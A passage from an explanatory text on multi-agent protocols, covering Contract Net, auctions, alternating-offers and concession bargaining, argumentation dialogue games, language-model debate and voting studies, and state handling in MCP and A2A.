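Smith accepted that a contractor might win several tasks and had it do them in the order the awards arrived. He considered letting contractors refuse awards, but this would require at least one more message per task. He also considered limiting each contractor to one open bid at a time, but contractors would then sit idle while waiting to hear whether they had won. Queueing is tolerable when all the computers belong to one system, but if Sally needs her figs by Friday, a contractor with other tasks queued ahead of hers may deliver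 them too late.

*The Contract-Net with Confirmation Protocol* (Schillo, Fischer and Knabe, 2001) shows how much capacity the cautious approach wastes. In one example, 100 managers have one task each, and 100 contractors can do one task each. If every contractor bids on one task chosen at random, the chance that a particular task gets no bids is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so about 37 tasks go undone while 37 contractors sit idle.

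Their solution is to postpone the commitment, so bids don't bind anyone. After the deadline, Sally asks the lowest bidder, Lena, whether she can still do the job. If Lena agrees, she is committed. If she refuses or doesn't answer in time, Sally asks Omar and then, if necessary, Tess. Lena can therefore bid on all three jobs and commit only when a seller asks her to confirm. This adds two messages if the best bidder agrees and, in the worst case, two for every contractor.

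This flexibility means Sally can rely less on a bid, because a haulier can bid low to get to the top of several lists and then refuse without penalty under the protocol. Schillo and colleagues mention an alternative, levelled commitments, in which a contractor can withdraw from a binding deal by paying a penalty.

### Auctions and honest bids

In the haulage example, Lena's profit depends on how well she guesses what the others will bid. She could have asked for $8 and still won, but at $10 she would have lost to Omar. A second-price auction removes the need to guess. Each bidder sends one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the highest of the other bids.

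Suppose Sally auctions a crate of figs that is worth $10 to Bob. Bids are in whole dollars, the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, and Bob loses ties. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) shows why he should bid $10 by looking at what happens when he raises his bid from b to b + 1. The raise matters only when the highest rival bid is exactly b, in which case he wins, pays b and gains 10 − b. Raising a bid below $10 therefore either helps him or makes no difference, and raising a bid above $10 either hurts him or makes no difference. This holds whatever the others bid, so Bob doesn't have to guess.

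Sally can use the same rule to hire a haulier: the lowest bidder wins and is paid the second-lowest bid. Lena, Omar and Tess then do best by bidding their true costs of $4, $7 and $9. Lena wins and receives $7. Sally pays $1 more than in the Contract Net example, but she can be confident that the job went to the haulier with the lowest cost.

But the hauliers have to trust Sally, because only she sees the bids. She could invent a rival bid of $5 and pay Lena $5.

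Even when honesty is an agent's best strategy, the agent may not recognize this. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) compares sealed bids with an ascending clock auction, where the price rises step by step and each bidder decides whether to stay in. The last remaining bidder wins at the price where the last rival dropped out, so the outcome should be the same as in the sealed version. The decision is easier in the clock auction because bidders can see at each step that staying in can't hurt them while the price is below what the item is worth to them.

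They ran auctions with three bidders and values from $0 to $49. The table shows how far the average bid was below the true value:

| Model | Sealed bid | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $0.50 | $0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $1.60 | $1.20 |
| GPT-4o | $3.30 | $0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | $5.30 | $0.30 |

Zhu and colleagues chose models that still made mistakes, because more capable models already bid close to their true values and left the clock little to improve. Listing the possible outcomes in the prompt roughly halved the weaker models' errors, but prompting them to think about their opponents' beliefs made them play worse overall.

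### Taking turns to make offers

Bob and Sally can also bargain directly. Suppose the figs cost Sally $5 and are worth $15 to Bob, so a sale creates a gain of $10 for them to share. Under the alternating-offers protocol, one of them proposes a price. The other either accepts it, which ends the bargaining, or refuses and makes the next proposal. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a deal by a discount factor d, which is less than 1. If d is 0.9, a gain of $5 in the next round is worth $4.50 now.

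The economist Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1982 that if both agents are rational and have the same d, whoever goes first gets 1/(1 + d) of the gain, and the other agent accepts at once. The reasoning is short if we assume that an agent expects the same share, x, whenever it is its turn to propose:

1. If Bob refuses Sally's offer, he proposes next and gets x, which is worth d·x to him now.
2. Sally therefore has to offer him d·x, and she has no reason to offer more.
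3. She keeps 1 − d·x. This is also x, so x = 1 − d·x, which gives x = 1/(1 + d).

With d = 0.9, x is 1/1.9, or about 0.526. If Sally goes first, she gets $5.26 and Bob gets $4.74, so the price is $10.26. If Bob goes first, it is $9.74. Going first is worth 52 cents, and this advantage disappears as d approaches 1.

In *Binding Agreements I*, Ray (2006) proves the result without assuming a constant share and also covers agents that differ in patience. If Sally's d is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.8, she gets 71% of the gain when she goes first and 64% when he does, so patience matters more here than who goes first.

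The result excludes empty threats. Suppose Sally vows to refuse any deal that gives her less than $7. Even if she were sure of getting $7 in the next round, it would be worth only $6.30 to her now, so she would do better to accept an offer of $6.50 from Bob.

Alternating offers are efficient in theory because the agents agree immediately and lose nothing to delay. But the protocol doesn't force them to agree, and two stubborn agents could refuse each other's offers forever. The prediction also requires each agent to know the other's gain and patience. With three or more agents, the prediction fails even if they are rational. Ray shows that with three agents and d above one half, many outcomes are possible, some of them wasteful.

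Small changes to the rules also matter. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea (2015) let both agents publicly commit to a share before each round. As the cost of committing approaches zero and the number of possible rounds grows, the two agents' shares swap, so the agent that goes first gets d/(1 + d). Sally would then get $4.74 if she went first.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 25 million negotiations on eBay's Best Offer system, which uses alternating offers. The analysis found that more patient buyers got lower prices.

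Language-model agents take longer to agree than theory predicts. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models, in which the seller didn't know how much demand the buyer faced. The agents agreed in 98.9% of cases but took an average of 2.98 rounds instead of the predicted 1.25. The delay lost 21–34% of the possible gain. The weakest group of models accepted deals that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest.

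The discount factors in the prompts accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment's settings caused in how the agents split the gain. An owner can therefore tell its agent to be more patient than the owner is. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the buyer's share rose from 42% to 51% in negotiations between GPT-5-mini agents but fell with some Gemini models.

### Concessions that can't be taken back

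In the monotonic concession protocol, both agents propose a deal at the same time in each round. After the first round, each agent either repeats its last proposal or concedes by proposing a deal that the other agent likes better. They reach agreement when either agent finds the other's proposal at least as good as its own. If neither concedes in a round, the negotiation ends without a deal.

The monotonic concession protocol guarantees that the negotiation ends, which alternating offers don't. As Endriss (2006) explains in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, each concession replaces an agent's proposal with one the other agent prefers. If the number of possible deals is finite, neither agent can concede forever, and a round without a concession ends the negotiation.

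The protocol doesn't determine who should concede. The economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed that the agent with more to lose from a breakdown should do so. Let u(own) be an agent's gain from its own proposal and u(other) its gain from the other agent's proposal. Its willingness to risk a breakdown is

Z = (u(own) − u(other)) / u(own)

If Sally gains $9 from her own proposal and $3 from Bob's, her Z is (9 − 3)/9, or 0.67. She should hold out only if she thinks Bob is less than 67% likely to refuse her proposal. The agent with the lower Z concedes just enough to make the other agent's Z the lower one. If the two are equal, both agents concede.

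Suppose Bob and Sally can name any whole-dollar price from $8 to $14. Sally's gain is the price minus $5, and Bob's is $15 minus the price. Each starts with the price that suits them best:

| Round | Sally's price | Bob's price | Sally's Z | Bob's Z | Who concedes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $14 | $8 | 0.67 | 0.86 | Sally |
| 2 | $11 | $8 | 0.50 | 0.43 | Bob |
| 3 | $11 | $10 | 0.17 | 0.20 | Sally |
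| 4 | $10 | $10 | | | They agree |

Sally goes straight from $14 to $11 because at $12 her Z would only equal Bob's.

The final price of $10 gives the largest possible product of the two gains, 5 × 5 = 25. This is no accident. Writing the agents as 1 and 2 and their proposals as x₁ and x₂, some rearranging shows that

Z₁ ≤ Z₂ exactly when u₁(x₁)·u₂(x₁) ≤ u₁(x₂)·u₂(x₂)

The agent whose proposal has the smaller product therefore always concedes. A deal with the largest product is also efficient, since no other deal would make one agent better off without making the other worse off.

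Zeuthen's rule can fail at the last step. Suppose only odd prices are allowed, and Sally is asking for $11 while Bob is offering $9. Their Z values are equal, so under the rule both must concede, and a coin toss settles the price. But if Sally knows that Bob will concede, she can stay at $11 and sell at that price. If Bob reasons in the same way, neither concedes and they lose the deal.

Endriss describes a simpler protocol that avoids this. Each agent submits one proposal, and the proposal with the larger product wins. A coin toss settles ties. Neither agent can do better than to propose its favourite among the deals with the largest product.

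Both protocols assume that the agents know each other's gains. Bob can easily tell whether Sally has made a concession by checking which of her two proposals is better for him. But to compute her Z, he has to know her costs, which she may want to hide or misstate.

Endriss's lecture slides *Bilateral Negotiation* (2006) give an example in which a negotiator gains by lying. Two postal workers both have letters for the same two houses, one a mile from the post office and the other two miles away in a different direction. Visiting both takes a six-mile round trip, so they agree to visit one each. Whoever gets the near house saves four miles and the other saves two. If they toss a coin, each can expect to save three. Now suppose one worker hides his letter for the near house. He then seems to save nothing if he is sent to the far house, since he has to go there anyway, so sending him to the near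 house gives the largest product of the two workers' apparent savings. He delivers the hidden letter there and saves four miles for certain. A second-price auction is better protected against lying, because a bidder can't gain by misstating its own value.

With three or more agents, it isn't clear what counts as a concession, and Endriss considers seven definitions. If a concession only has to be better for at least one other agent, bargaining may never end, since an agent can alternate between two proposals that are each better for a different opponent.

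Yolum and Singh (2007) adapted the idea of concession to commitments, which are promises agents make. An agent that commits too readily takes on risk, but agents that are too cautious may deadlock.

### Testing the rules on A2A messages

The A2A standard covers how agents exchange messages and tasks, but not whether their offers make sense. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) adds rules for alternating offers and sealed-bid auctions to A2A messages and tests them with two small Llama models, both much less capable than today's best models.

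In the bargaining task, two agents divided 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good at 2 points per unit and the second at 1, and the other agent had the opposite values. The best deal gives each agent all of its preferred good, for a total of 400 points. Splitting both goods evenly produces only 300, or 75% of the maximum.

Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 trials per model in each of three set-ups. In free dialogue, the agents discussed a division. In the structured set-up, they had to use fixed types of message for offering, accepting and leaving. The checked set-up added a program that read every message before delivery. It returned messages that broke a firm rule, such as an offer made after the deadline. It delivered but flagged suspicious ones, such as an offer worse for the agent making it than its previous offer. In bargaining over a price, though, flagging worse offers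 would flag ordinary concessions.

| Model | Set-up | Trials with a deal | Average value of deals, as a share of the maximum | Standard deviation, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free dialogue | 90% (about 97% corrected) | 75.3% | 10.2 |
| | Structured | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 |
| | Structured and checked | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free dialogue | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 |
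| | Structured | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 |
| | Structured and checked | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 |

The software that scored free dialogue missed some deals. Albayaydh and Zhao read the three trials it had marked as failures for the smaller model and found that two had ended in agreement. In one of these, the agents had settled on a division without using the word "ACCEPT". With both counted, free dialogue succeeded in 29 of 30 trials, so structured messages produced only one more deal. For Llama 4 Scout, structured messages produced two more deals than free dialogue, but Albayaydh and Zhao do not report checking the trials marked as failures for that model.

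Structure seems to have helped Llama 4 Scout find better deals, while the smaller model did little better than an even split. The checks made the smaller model's results more consistent. They had almost no effect for Llama 4 Scout, and the small drop in variation could be due to chance.

In the auction task, three agents bid for one item under the second-price rule, again with message checking. The agent that valued the item most won all 30 auctions with each model. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was exactly its true value of 90 every time. Llama 3.1 8B's winning bid was exactly 90 only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

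Those inaccurate bids did no harm because the next-highest value was 65, so any bid between 75 and 100 won the item. If a rival had bid 85, a bid of 75 would have lost an item worth 90. An owner who looked only at who won would have missed the difference between the models. The checking program can't detect this difference either, because a bid of 75 has the right form and the true value is private. FIPA's rule about sincere "inform" messages has a similar problem, since it depends on beliefs that nobody else can see.

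In the third task, three agents, each with private costs, had to divide five jobs and all accept exactly the same division within six rounds. They succeeded in only one of 24 trials (4.2%), with a division that reached 52.2% efficiency. Albayaydh and Zhao then ran out of their daily allowance of model calls, so they never ran the structured set-ups. They also found that their code had imposed the same strict message format in every set-up, so the 24 trials weren't free dialogue, and they had kept no transcripts to show what went wrong. So the result can't show whether structure helps three agents agree. Under Contract Net, the agents wouldn't have had to agree unanimously, because a manager would have awarded each job based on their bids.

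## Protocols for arguing out a disagreement

If Bob doubts that Sally's figs are fresh, she can't settle the disagreement by lowering the price. She has to give him reasons, and he needs a way to question them. Dialogue games are protocols for this kind of exchange, with rules for which replies an agent may or must give to a statement.

*Dialogue Games for Agent Argumentation* (McBurney and Parsons, 2009) explains why agent designers became interested in dialogue games. General languages such as KQML and FIPA's give an agent too many possible messages to choose from at each turn, and a dialogue game narrows the choice. Unlike the games economists study, dialogue games have no payoffs and often no winner.

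### Types of dialogue and their rules

The argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe sorted dialogues by what the participants know at the start, what each of them wants, and which goals they share:

- **Information-seeking:** Bob asks Sally something that he thinks she knows, such as the price.
- **Inquiry:** neither knows the answer, and they look for it together, as the agents in the mammogram example did.
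- **Persuasion:** Sally tries to get Bob to accept that the figs are fresh.
- **Negotiation:** they bargain over the price.
- **Deliberation:** they decide together what to do, such as how to get the figs to a party.
- **Eristic:** they quarrel to air their grievances.

One purchase can include several of these types. The type also doesn't show what the participants want, since an agent may enter a negotiation only to delay a deal or collect information.

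McBurney and Parsons divide the rules of a dialogue game into seven parts:

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Commencement | When the dialogue begins | Sally makes a claim |
| Locutions | Which utterances exist | Claiming, challenging, conceding |
| Combination of locutions | Which utterances may or must follow others | Sally must defend or withdraw a claim that Bob challenges |
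| Commitments | What an utterance adds to the speaker's public record | A claim adds the statement claimed |
| Combination of commitments | What happens when commitments conflict | The older statement stays until the speaker withdraws it |
| Speaker order | Who may speak | The agents alternate |
| Termination | When the dialogue ends | Bob concedes or Sally withdraws |

The public record is called a commitment store. Each speaker has one, which both can read. It lists the statements that the speaker must defend or withdraw, whereas the social commitments in a purchase are promises to do something. The philosopher Charles Hamblin, who introduced the idea, described the store as "a kind of persona of beliefs" that needn't match what the speaker thinks.

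Bob can see which statements are in Sally's store, so he can check whether she follows rules about it, which he can't do for FIPA's rule for "inform". *An analysis of formal inter-agent dialogues* (Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, 2002) treats the two agents' stores together as the state of the dialogue. The stores don't record which challenges are still unanswered, so some games also track which utterance replies to which.

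### An argument about figs

Prakken (2005), in *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation*, builds a game on those replies. Every move after the opening one must attack or surrender to an earlier move by the other side:

| Move | Replies that attack it | Replies that surrender to it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim p | Why p? | Concede p |
| Why p? | p since q | Retract p |
| p since q | Why q?, or a counterargument that defeats it | Concede q (or p, if the argument is itself a counterargument) |
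| Concede, retract | None | None |

A claim or a concession adds a statement to the speaker's store, and an argument adds its conclusion and its premises. A retraction removes a statement, and a challenge changes neither store.

The replies also determine who is winning at any point. An attacking move, which here includes the opening claim, is "in" if the other side has surrendered to it or if every attack on it is "out", and it is "out" otherwise. The agent that made the opening claim is winning when that claim is "in".

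Prakken's stricter version adds two rules. The losing agent has the turn until it is winning, and every reply must be relevant. An attack is relevant if it changes who is winning, and a surrender is relevant if an attack at the same point would have changed who is winning.

In the table below, Sally claims that her figs are fresh. Bob's counterargument in move 5 is strong enough to defeat her argument in move 3.

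| Move | Sally's store | Bob's store | Winning | Legal next moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sally: fresh | fresh | empty | Sally | Bob: ask why, or concede "fresh" |
| 2. Bob: why fresh? | fresh | empty | Bob | Sally: give a reason, or retract "fresh" |
| 3. Sally: fresh, since picked yesterday | fresh, picked yesterday | empty | Sally | Bob: ask why "picked yesterday", counter the argument, or concede either statement |
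| 4. Bob: I concede "picked yesterday" | fresh, picked yesterday | picked yesterday | Sally | Bob: counter the argument, or concede "fresh" |
| 5. Bob: not fresh, since the van was hot | fresh, picked yesterday | picked yesterday, hot van, not fresh | Bob | Sally: ask why "hot van", counter the argument, concede either of its statements, give another reason for "fresh", or retract "fresh" |
| 6. Sally: why "hot van"? | fresh, picked yesterday | picked yesterday, hot van, not fresh | Sally | Bob: give a reason, retract "hot van", find another counterargument to move 3, or concede "fresh" |
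| 7. Bob: I retract "hot van" | fresh, picked yesterday | picked yesterday, not fresh | Sally | Bob: find another counterargument to move 3, or concede "fresh" |
| 8. Bob: I concede "fresh" | fresh, picked yesterday | picked yesterday, not fresh, fresh | Sally | none |

The replies form a tree:

```
1 Sally: fresh
|-- 2 Bob: why fresh?
|   `-- 3 Sally: fresh, since picked yesterday
|       |-- 4 Bob: concede "picked yesterday"
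|       `-- 5 Bob: not fresh, since the van was hot
|           `-- 6 Sally: why "hot van"?
|               `-- 7 Bob: retract "hot van"
`-- 8 Bob: concede "fresh"
```

After move 6, anyone can work out who is winning from the bottom up. Nobody has answered move 6, so it is in. That puts move 5 out, move 3 in, move 2 out and move 1 in, so Sally is winning. After move 8 it is Bob's turn, but no reply can change the status of a claim he has conceded, so the dialogue ends.

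Bob's store ends up containing both "fresh" and "not fresh". He can retract only a statement that Sally has challenged, and the rules let her challenge the premises of his argument but not its conclusion. Prakken considers an extra rule requiring each store to be consistent, but here it would stop Bob from conceding. Prakken acknowledges a tension between replies, which affect one line of the argument, and commitments, which hold for the whole dialogue.

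### What the relevance rule costs

The relevance rule stops agents from reopening lines of argument that no longer matter, but still lets them go back and try a different reply. Some older games let an agent reply only once to each move. This saves time, but Prakken shows that it can be unfair, because an agent may notice a good objection only after using its reply.

The strict turn rule also has a drawback, because an agent must stop as soon as it is winning, even if it has a second objection ready. That suits a quick exchange but not a parliamentary debate, where speakers have to answer everything in the previous speech. Prakken's looser version lets the speaker add further attacks before the other side replies.

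Relevance here depends only on the structure of the replies, so Prakken's example, "You owe me 50,000 dollars since the earth is round", could count as a relevant argument. Requiring every move to have a visible target also excludes some legitimate tactics, such as a cross-examiner's harmless-looking questions that lead a witness into a contradiction.

The rules don't guarantee that a dialogue ends either, because Bob can challenge the premises of every new argument. Prakken expects most real dialogues to stop by agreement or by an outside decision. Since there is a current winner at every point, Bob can't avoid losing merely by refusing to concede. But under the strict rule the speaker is normally ahead at the end of a turn, so whoever decides when to stop may also decide who wins.

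### Confident, careful and skeptical agents

Parsons and colleagues guarantee that a dialogue ends by stopping it when an agent repeats itself. In their persuasion protocol, one agent, Sally, asserts a statement to another, Bob. Bob accepts it if he can. If he can't, he asserts the opposite if he can, and otherwise challenges the statement. If he challenges it, Sally states her grounds, and he responds to each in turn in the same way. An agent that can't make the required move concedes.

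Each agent has a finite set of beliefs, so it eventually runs out of new things to assert or challenge. *Properties and complexity of some formal inter-agent dialogues* (Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, 2003) shows that in an information-seeking dialogue the number of moves grows at most in proportion to the number of beliefs the answering agent holds.

How the dialogue turns out depends on the agents' attitudes, which determine what they are willing to assert and accept:

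| Test that a statement must pass | Attitude to asserting | Attitude to accepting |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has an argument for it | Confident | Credulous |
| The agent has no stronger argument for the opposite | Careful | Cautious |
| The argument survives every counterargument the agent can build | Thoughtful | Skeptical |

In each case an agent reasons from its own beliefs and the other's commitment store. Suppose Sally knows that she picked the figs yesterday but has also seen mould on them, which is stronger evidence that they are not fresh. If she is confident, she may still claim that they are fresh, but if she is careful, she is not allowed to. If Bob is credulous, he will believe any answer she gives to his question, since she always has some argument for it.

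The burden of proof is on the persuader. If Bob is cautious and his argument against freshness is exactly as strong as Sally's argument for it, she fails to persuade him.

More demanding attitudes also require more computation. Even deciding whether a set of beliefs contains a consistent argument for a given conclusion is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and computer scientists believe such problems are harder than those in NP. Thoughtful and skeptical agents must then check the counterarguments.

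### Whether agreement is sound

If Sally is thoughtful and Bob is skeptical, she can't get him to accept something that she has a better argument against. It is tempting to conclude that whatever they agree on is well founded. Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2003), in *On the Outcomes of Formal Inter-agent Dialogues*, prove that this is wrong. Applied to the figs, their counterexample looks like this:

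| Sally's beliefs | Bob's beliefs |
|---|---|
| She picked the figs yesterday | Figs that travel in a hot van aren't fresh (strong) |
| Figs picked yesterday are fresh | |
| The van was hot (strong) | |

Sally claims that the figs are fresh. She doesn't know that heat spoils figs, so she has no reason to doubt this. Bob doesn't know about the van, so he has no objection and accepts the claim. Both have followed the rules honestly, but if they had pooled their beliefs, they would have rejected the claim.

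The order of the arguments can matter too. Suppose Sally has two arguments that Bob should buy:

- The figs come from Valley Farm, so they are ripe, and ripe figs are a good buy.
- The figs come from Valley Farm, so they will keep for two weeks, and figs that keep are a good buy.

Bob already thinks that the figs are ripe and that no ripe fig can keep for two weeks. If Sally argues from ripeness, he agrees. If she opens with how long they keep, she gives him grounds to doubt both arguments, and he won't accept the argument from ripeness afterwards. Each agent's starting beliefs are the same in both cases.

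Parsons and colleagues prove that the order stops mattering exactly when the agents accept what their combined beliefs support. In their view, someone who wants agents to be able to argue cleverly may welcome the influence of tactics, but someone designing a fair marketplace would want the outcome to depend only on what the agents know. The agents can guarantee this by stating everything they believe, which takes a lot of communication and computing. Stating only the relevant beliefs would be better, but the researchers don't know how to identify these in advance.

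Prakken's guarantee has a similar limit. He proves that the opening claim is in exactly when the premises the agents have successfully defended justify it. This holds for finite dialogues without surrenders in which somebody has made every counterargument the stated premises allow. If two of Sally's premises together undermine her claim and Bob doesn't notice, she wins anyway. Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the premises somebody stated.

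Agents can also misrepresent themselves. Bob can check Sally's store, but not whether she is thoughtful or merely confident, because that depends on counterarguments she may have kept to herself.

### Voting and consensus among language models

In a debate among language models, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers, and revise their own for one or more rounds. These debates usually have much looser rules than a dialogue game. No agent has to answer a challenge or withdraw a claim, and the state is the part of the transcript each agent can see. The designer chooses how long the debate lasts, what each agent sees, and how the group settles on an answer.

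Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, changed only the way of settling. Three agents, each playing a different expert, discussed questions from six tests. Under consensus, discussion continued until enough agents agreed on one answer. Under voting, the agents discussed for three rounds and then voted. The table gives average scores for Llama 3 8B, a small model, out of 100:

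| Test | One agent reasoning step by step | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (specialist science) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge tasks, where it led by an average of 2.8 points, and voting for reasoning tasks, where it led by 13.2. The 13.2-point lead is weaker evidence than it looks, because two thirds of it comes from the murder mysteries, where the small model had trouble following the prompt both alone and under consensus. The larger Llama 3 70B had no such trouble, and the big gap disappeared. Debate also beat a single 70B agent reasoning step by step in only a few cases.

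Approval voting, which lets an agent vote for as many answers as it likes, failed to produce a decision 59% of the time. The agents were so agreeable that they often voted for every answer.

*L-MAD* (2026) compared consensus and voting on legal reasoning. Consensus generally did better with models of 30 billion parameters or more, and voting did clearly better with models of 8 billion. The paper's explanation is that small models under pressure to agree adopt the first or dominant argument even if it is wrong. This explanation can't be complete, since Kaesberg and colleagues' small model did slightly better with consensus on all three knowledge tests.

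### More rounds, or less to read

Longer debates don't seem to help much. When Kaesberg and colleagues varied the discussion before the vote from one round to ten on StrategyQA, accuracy fell slightly with more rounds, apart from a jump at the tenth. Adding agents raised accuracy slightly. In a pilot for *When Order Matters* (2026), accuracy and agreement had largely levelled off by the fourth round.

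What the agents can see makes more difference. If they speak in a fixed order and each reads everything so far, only the first speaker's first answer is independent. Kaesberg and colleagues tried several changes to this on StrategyQA:

- Having every agent draft an answer before reading anyone else's raised accuracy by 3.3 points.
- Going further and ending the conversation altogether, so that agents saw only one another's solutions from the previous round, raised it by 7.4 points.
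- Letting agents share their reasoning but not their solutions lowered it by 6.4 points.

The agents thus did best when they talked least, although this result comes from one small model on one test. In the hidden-profile experiments, groups benefited similarly when every agent had to state its facts before the group began to agree.

*The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026) compares debates that differ in what agents can see of one another's answers, using 20 macroeconomic events with five runs of each. Agents that saw only the current round referred to one another more. Agents that never saw one another's answers produced the most diverse arguments. A version in which a judge reordered the speakers and silenced one each round reached agreement faster than one in which every agent saw the whole previous round. These measures don't show whether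 the conclusions were right, so faster agreement isn't necessarily an improvement.

### How much the arguing contributes

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used puzzles in which each character is a knight who tells the truth, a knave who lies, or a spy who may do either. Three agents first assigned a role to every character on their own. They then debated one character at a time and could revise their answers after each debate. The share of agents with a fully correct solution rose sharply:

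| Characters in the puzzle | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35% | 77% |
| 6 | 27% | 56% |
| 8 | 23% | 45% |

Most changes to the protocol had no statistically significant effect on accuracy, including a second pass through the characters, a different order of discussion, and letting agents see one another's confidence. The agents' initial accuracy mattered much more. Each extra 10 points of it was associated with about 6 more points of final accuracy. Adding a fourth agent also helped, but Wu and colleagues always added the strongest model, so the gain may come from its ability rather than the size of the group.

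Agents whose group started with a correct majority almost always ended up correct. When the majority was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the stronger models, recovered in 34% of cases, and the weaker Flash-Lite in only 4%. These reversals were rare, but they contributed more to final accuracy than any other kind of change.

The gains in the table may not all come from hearing other agents, since each agent also rechecked the puzzle one character at a time. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) separates the two effects. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 questions independently and disagreed on only 1,048 (21%). Each agent then reconsidered the disputed questions in three ways: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after reading their full reasoning. Of the 5,200 answers tested, 37% weren't stable even when the agent reconsidered alone, so counting every changed answer as an effect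 of debate would overstate that effect.

*Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites a more direct test by Choi and colleagues, who compared debate with independent answering, using the same method to choose the final answer in both. They found no significant difference in accuracy. According to *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), the evidence that debate improves answers depends on the task, the protocol and the baseline. Anyone considering a debate should first try having the same agents answer separately and then vote, which takes less computation.

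## The protocols language-model agents use now

The agents in these debates usually run inside one program, which passes messages between them. Agents with different owners need published rules, and three standards now provide them for different parts of a purchase. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers how Bob's agent uses a shop's tools, Agent2Agent (A2A) covers how it hands a task to another agent, and Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) covers the checkout.

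### In MCP, the client goes first

An MCP client is the application that runs the model, and an MCP server offers it tools and data. Suppose Sally's shop runs a server with tools for filling a basket and placing an order, and Bob's agent is the client. Under the current version, dated 28 July 2026, the client starts every interaction (Model Context Protocol, *Overview*, 2026). Bob's agent may send a request at any time. Sally's server must answer with a result or an error, and may send progress reports on that request before then, but it must not send requests of its own. To receive notifications of changes on the server, Bob's agent must open a stream for them, much as in FIPA's Subscribe protocol.

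The previous version, from November 2025, required the two sides to start with a handshake, exchanging protocol versions and capabilities. But keeping a session afterwards was the developer's choice, as Vaswani (2026) points out in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*. A server that kept a session issued an ID for it, and every later request had to include that ID. If Sally ran several copies of her server, Bob's agent had to keep returning to the copy that held its session, or the copies had to share a store of sessions.

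The July version of the Model Context Protocol removed both the handshake and the session. Each request now contains the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so Bob's agent can call a tool without sending anything first. The agent may ask what the server supports, and the server must be able to answer. A server must not rely on earlier requests for context, even those sent over the same connection, so any copy of Sally's server can handle any request.

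Bob's basket still has to be stored somewhere. In an example from the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers, a tool creates a basket and returns its ID, and the model includes the ID in later calls that add items. They report, without giving measurements, that this often works better than a hidden session, because the model can see the ID, reason about it and pass it from one tool to another. The ID works like a key in BSPL. It also orders the calls as BSPL would, because Bob's agent can't add figs until it has an ID, and only the first tool supplies one.

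Sally's server may need something from Bob partway through a request, such as a confirmation. Since it can't send a request, the exchange works like this:

1. Bob's agent calls the tool that places the order.
2. The server replies that it needs input. It includes its question and, optionally, a string that encodes how far it has got.
3. Bob's agent gets his answer and sends the original request again, with the answer and the string.
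4. The server places the order.

Bob's agent may stop after step 2, because the server must not assume that a client will try again. If the agent does try again, it must supply the answers and return the string unchanged. The maintainers point out that every question to a user traces back to something the user or the user's agent started.

The string comes back through Bob's agent, which could alter it. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* therefore requires the server to treat the string as if an attacker controlled it, and to protect it against tampering if a change could do more than make the request fail. The server should also include in the string the user's identity, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request. These measures still don't stop Bob's agent from sending the same valid string twice. If an order must go through only once, the server has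 to enforce that itself by keeping a record, even though the protocol is stateless.

A lost connection raises the same problem. The previous version let a client resume a broken stream and receive the messages it had missed. The new version removes this feature, and a client must now resend the request under a new request ID (Model Context Protocol, 2026, changelog). If the connection breaks while Sally's server is placing an order, Bob's agent can't tell whether the order went through, and the new request ID doesn't identify the request as a repeat. Sally would need a tool that takes an order number from the client, or some other way to recognize duplicates.

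State in MCP is therefore spread over several places:

| Information | Who keeps it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol version and capabilities | The client, which repeats them in every request | Both |
| The basket's ID | The client, in the model's conversation, and the server | Both |
| The basket's contents | The server | The server, and the client if a tool shows them |
| How far a half-finished request has got | The client, as a string | Only the server |

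The rule that the client always begins the exchange may loosen. The August 2026 roadmap for the Model Context Protocol includes plans for events that a server can start, so that clients don't have to keep asking for results. It also mentions a need to steer work in progress.

### In A2A, the serving agent keeps the record

A2A is for delegating work to another agent, and the client sees much less of that agent than of an MCP tool. According to *A2A v1.0*, a developer guide (Ghumare, 2026), the client gets a description of the agent, a task ID and the states the task passes through, but not the agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

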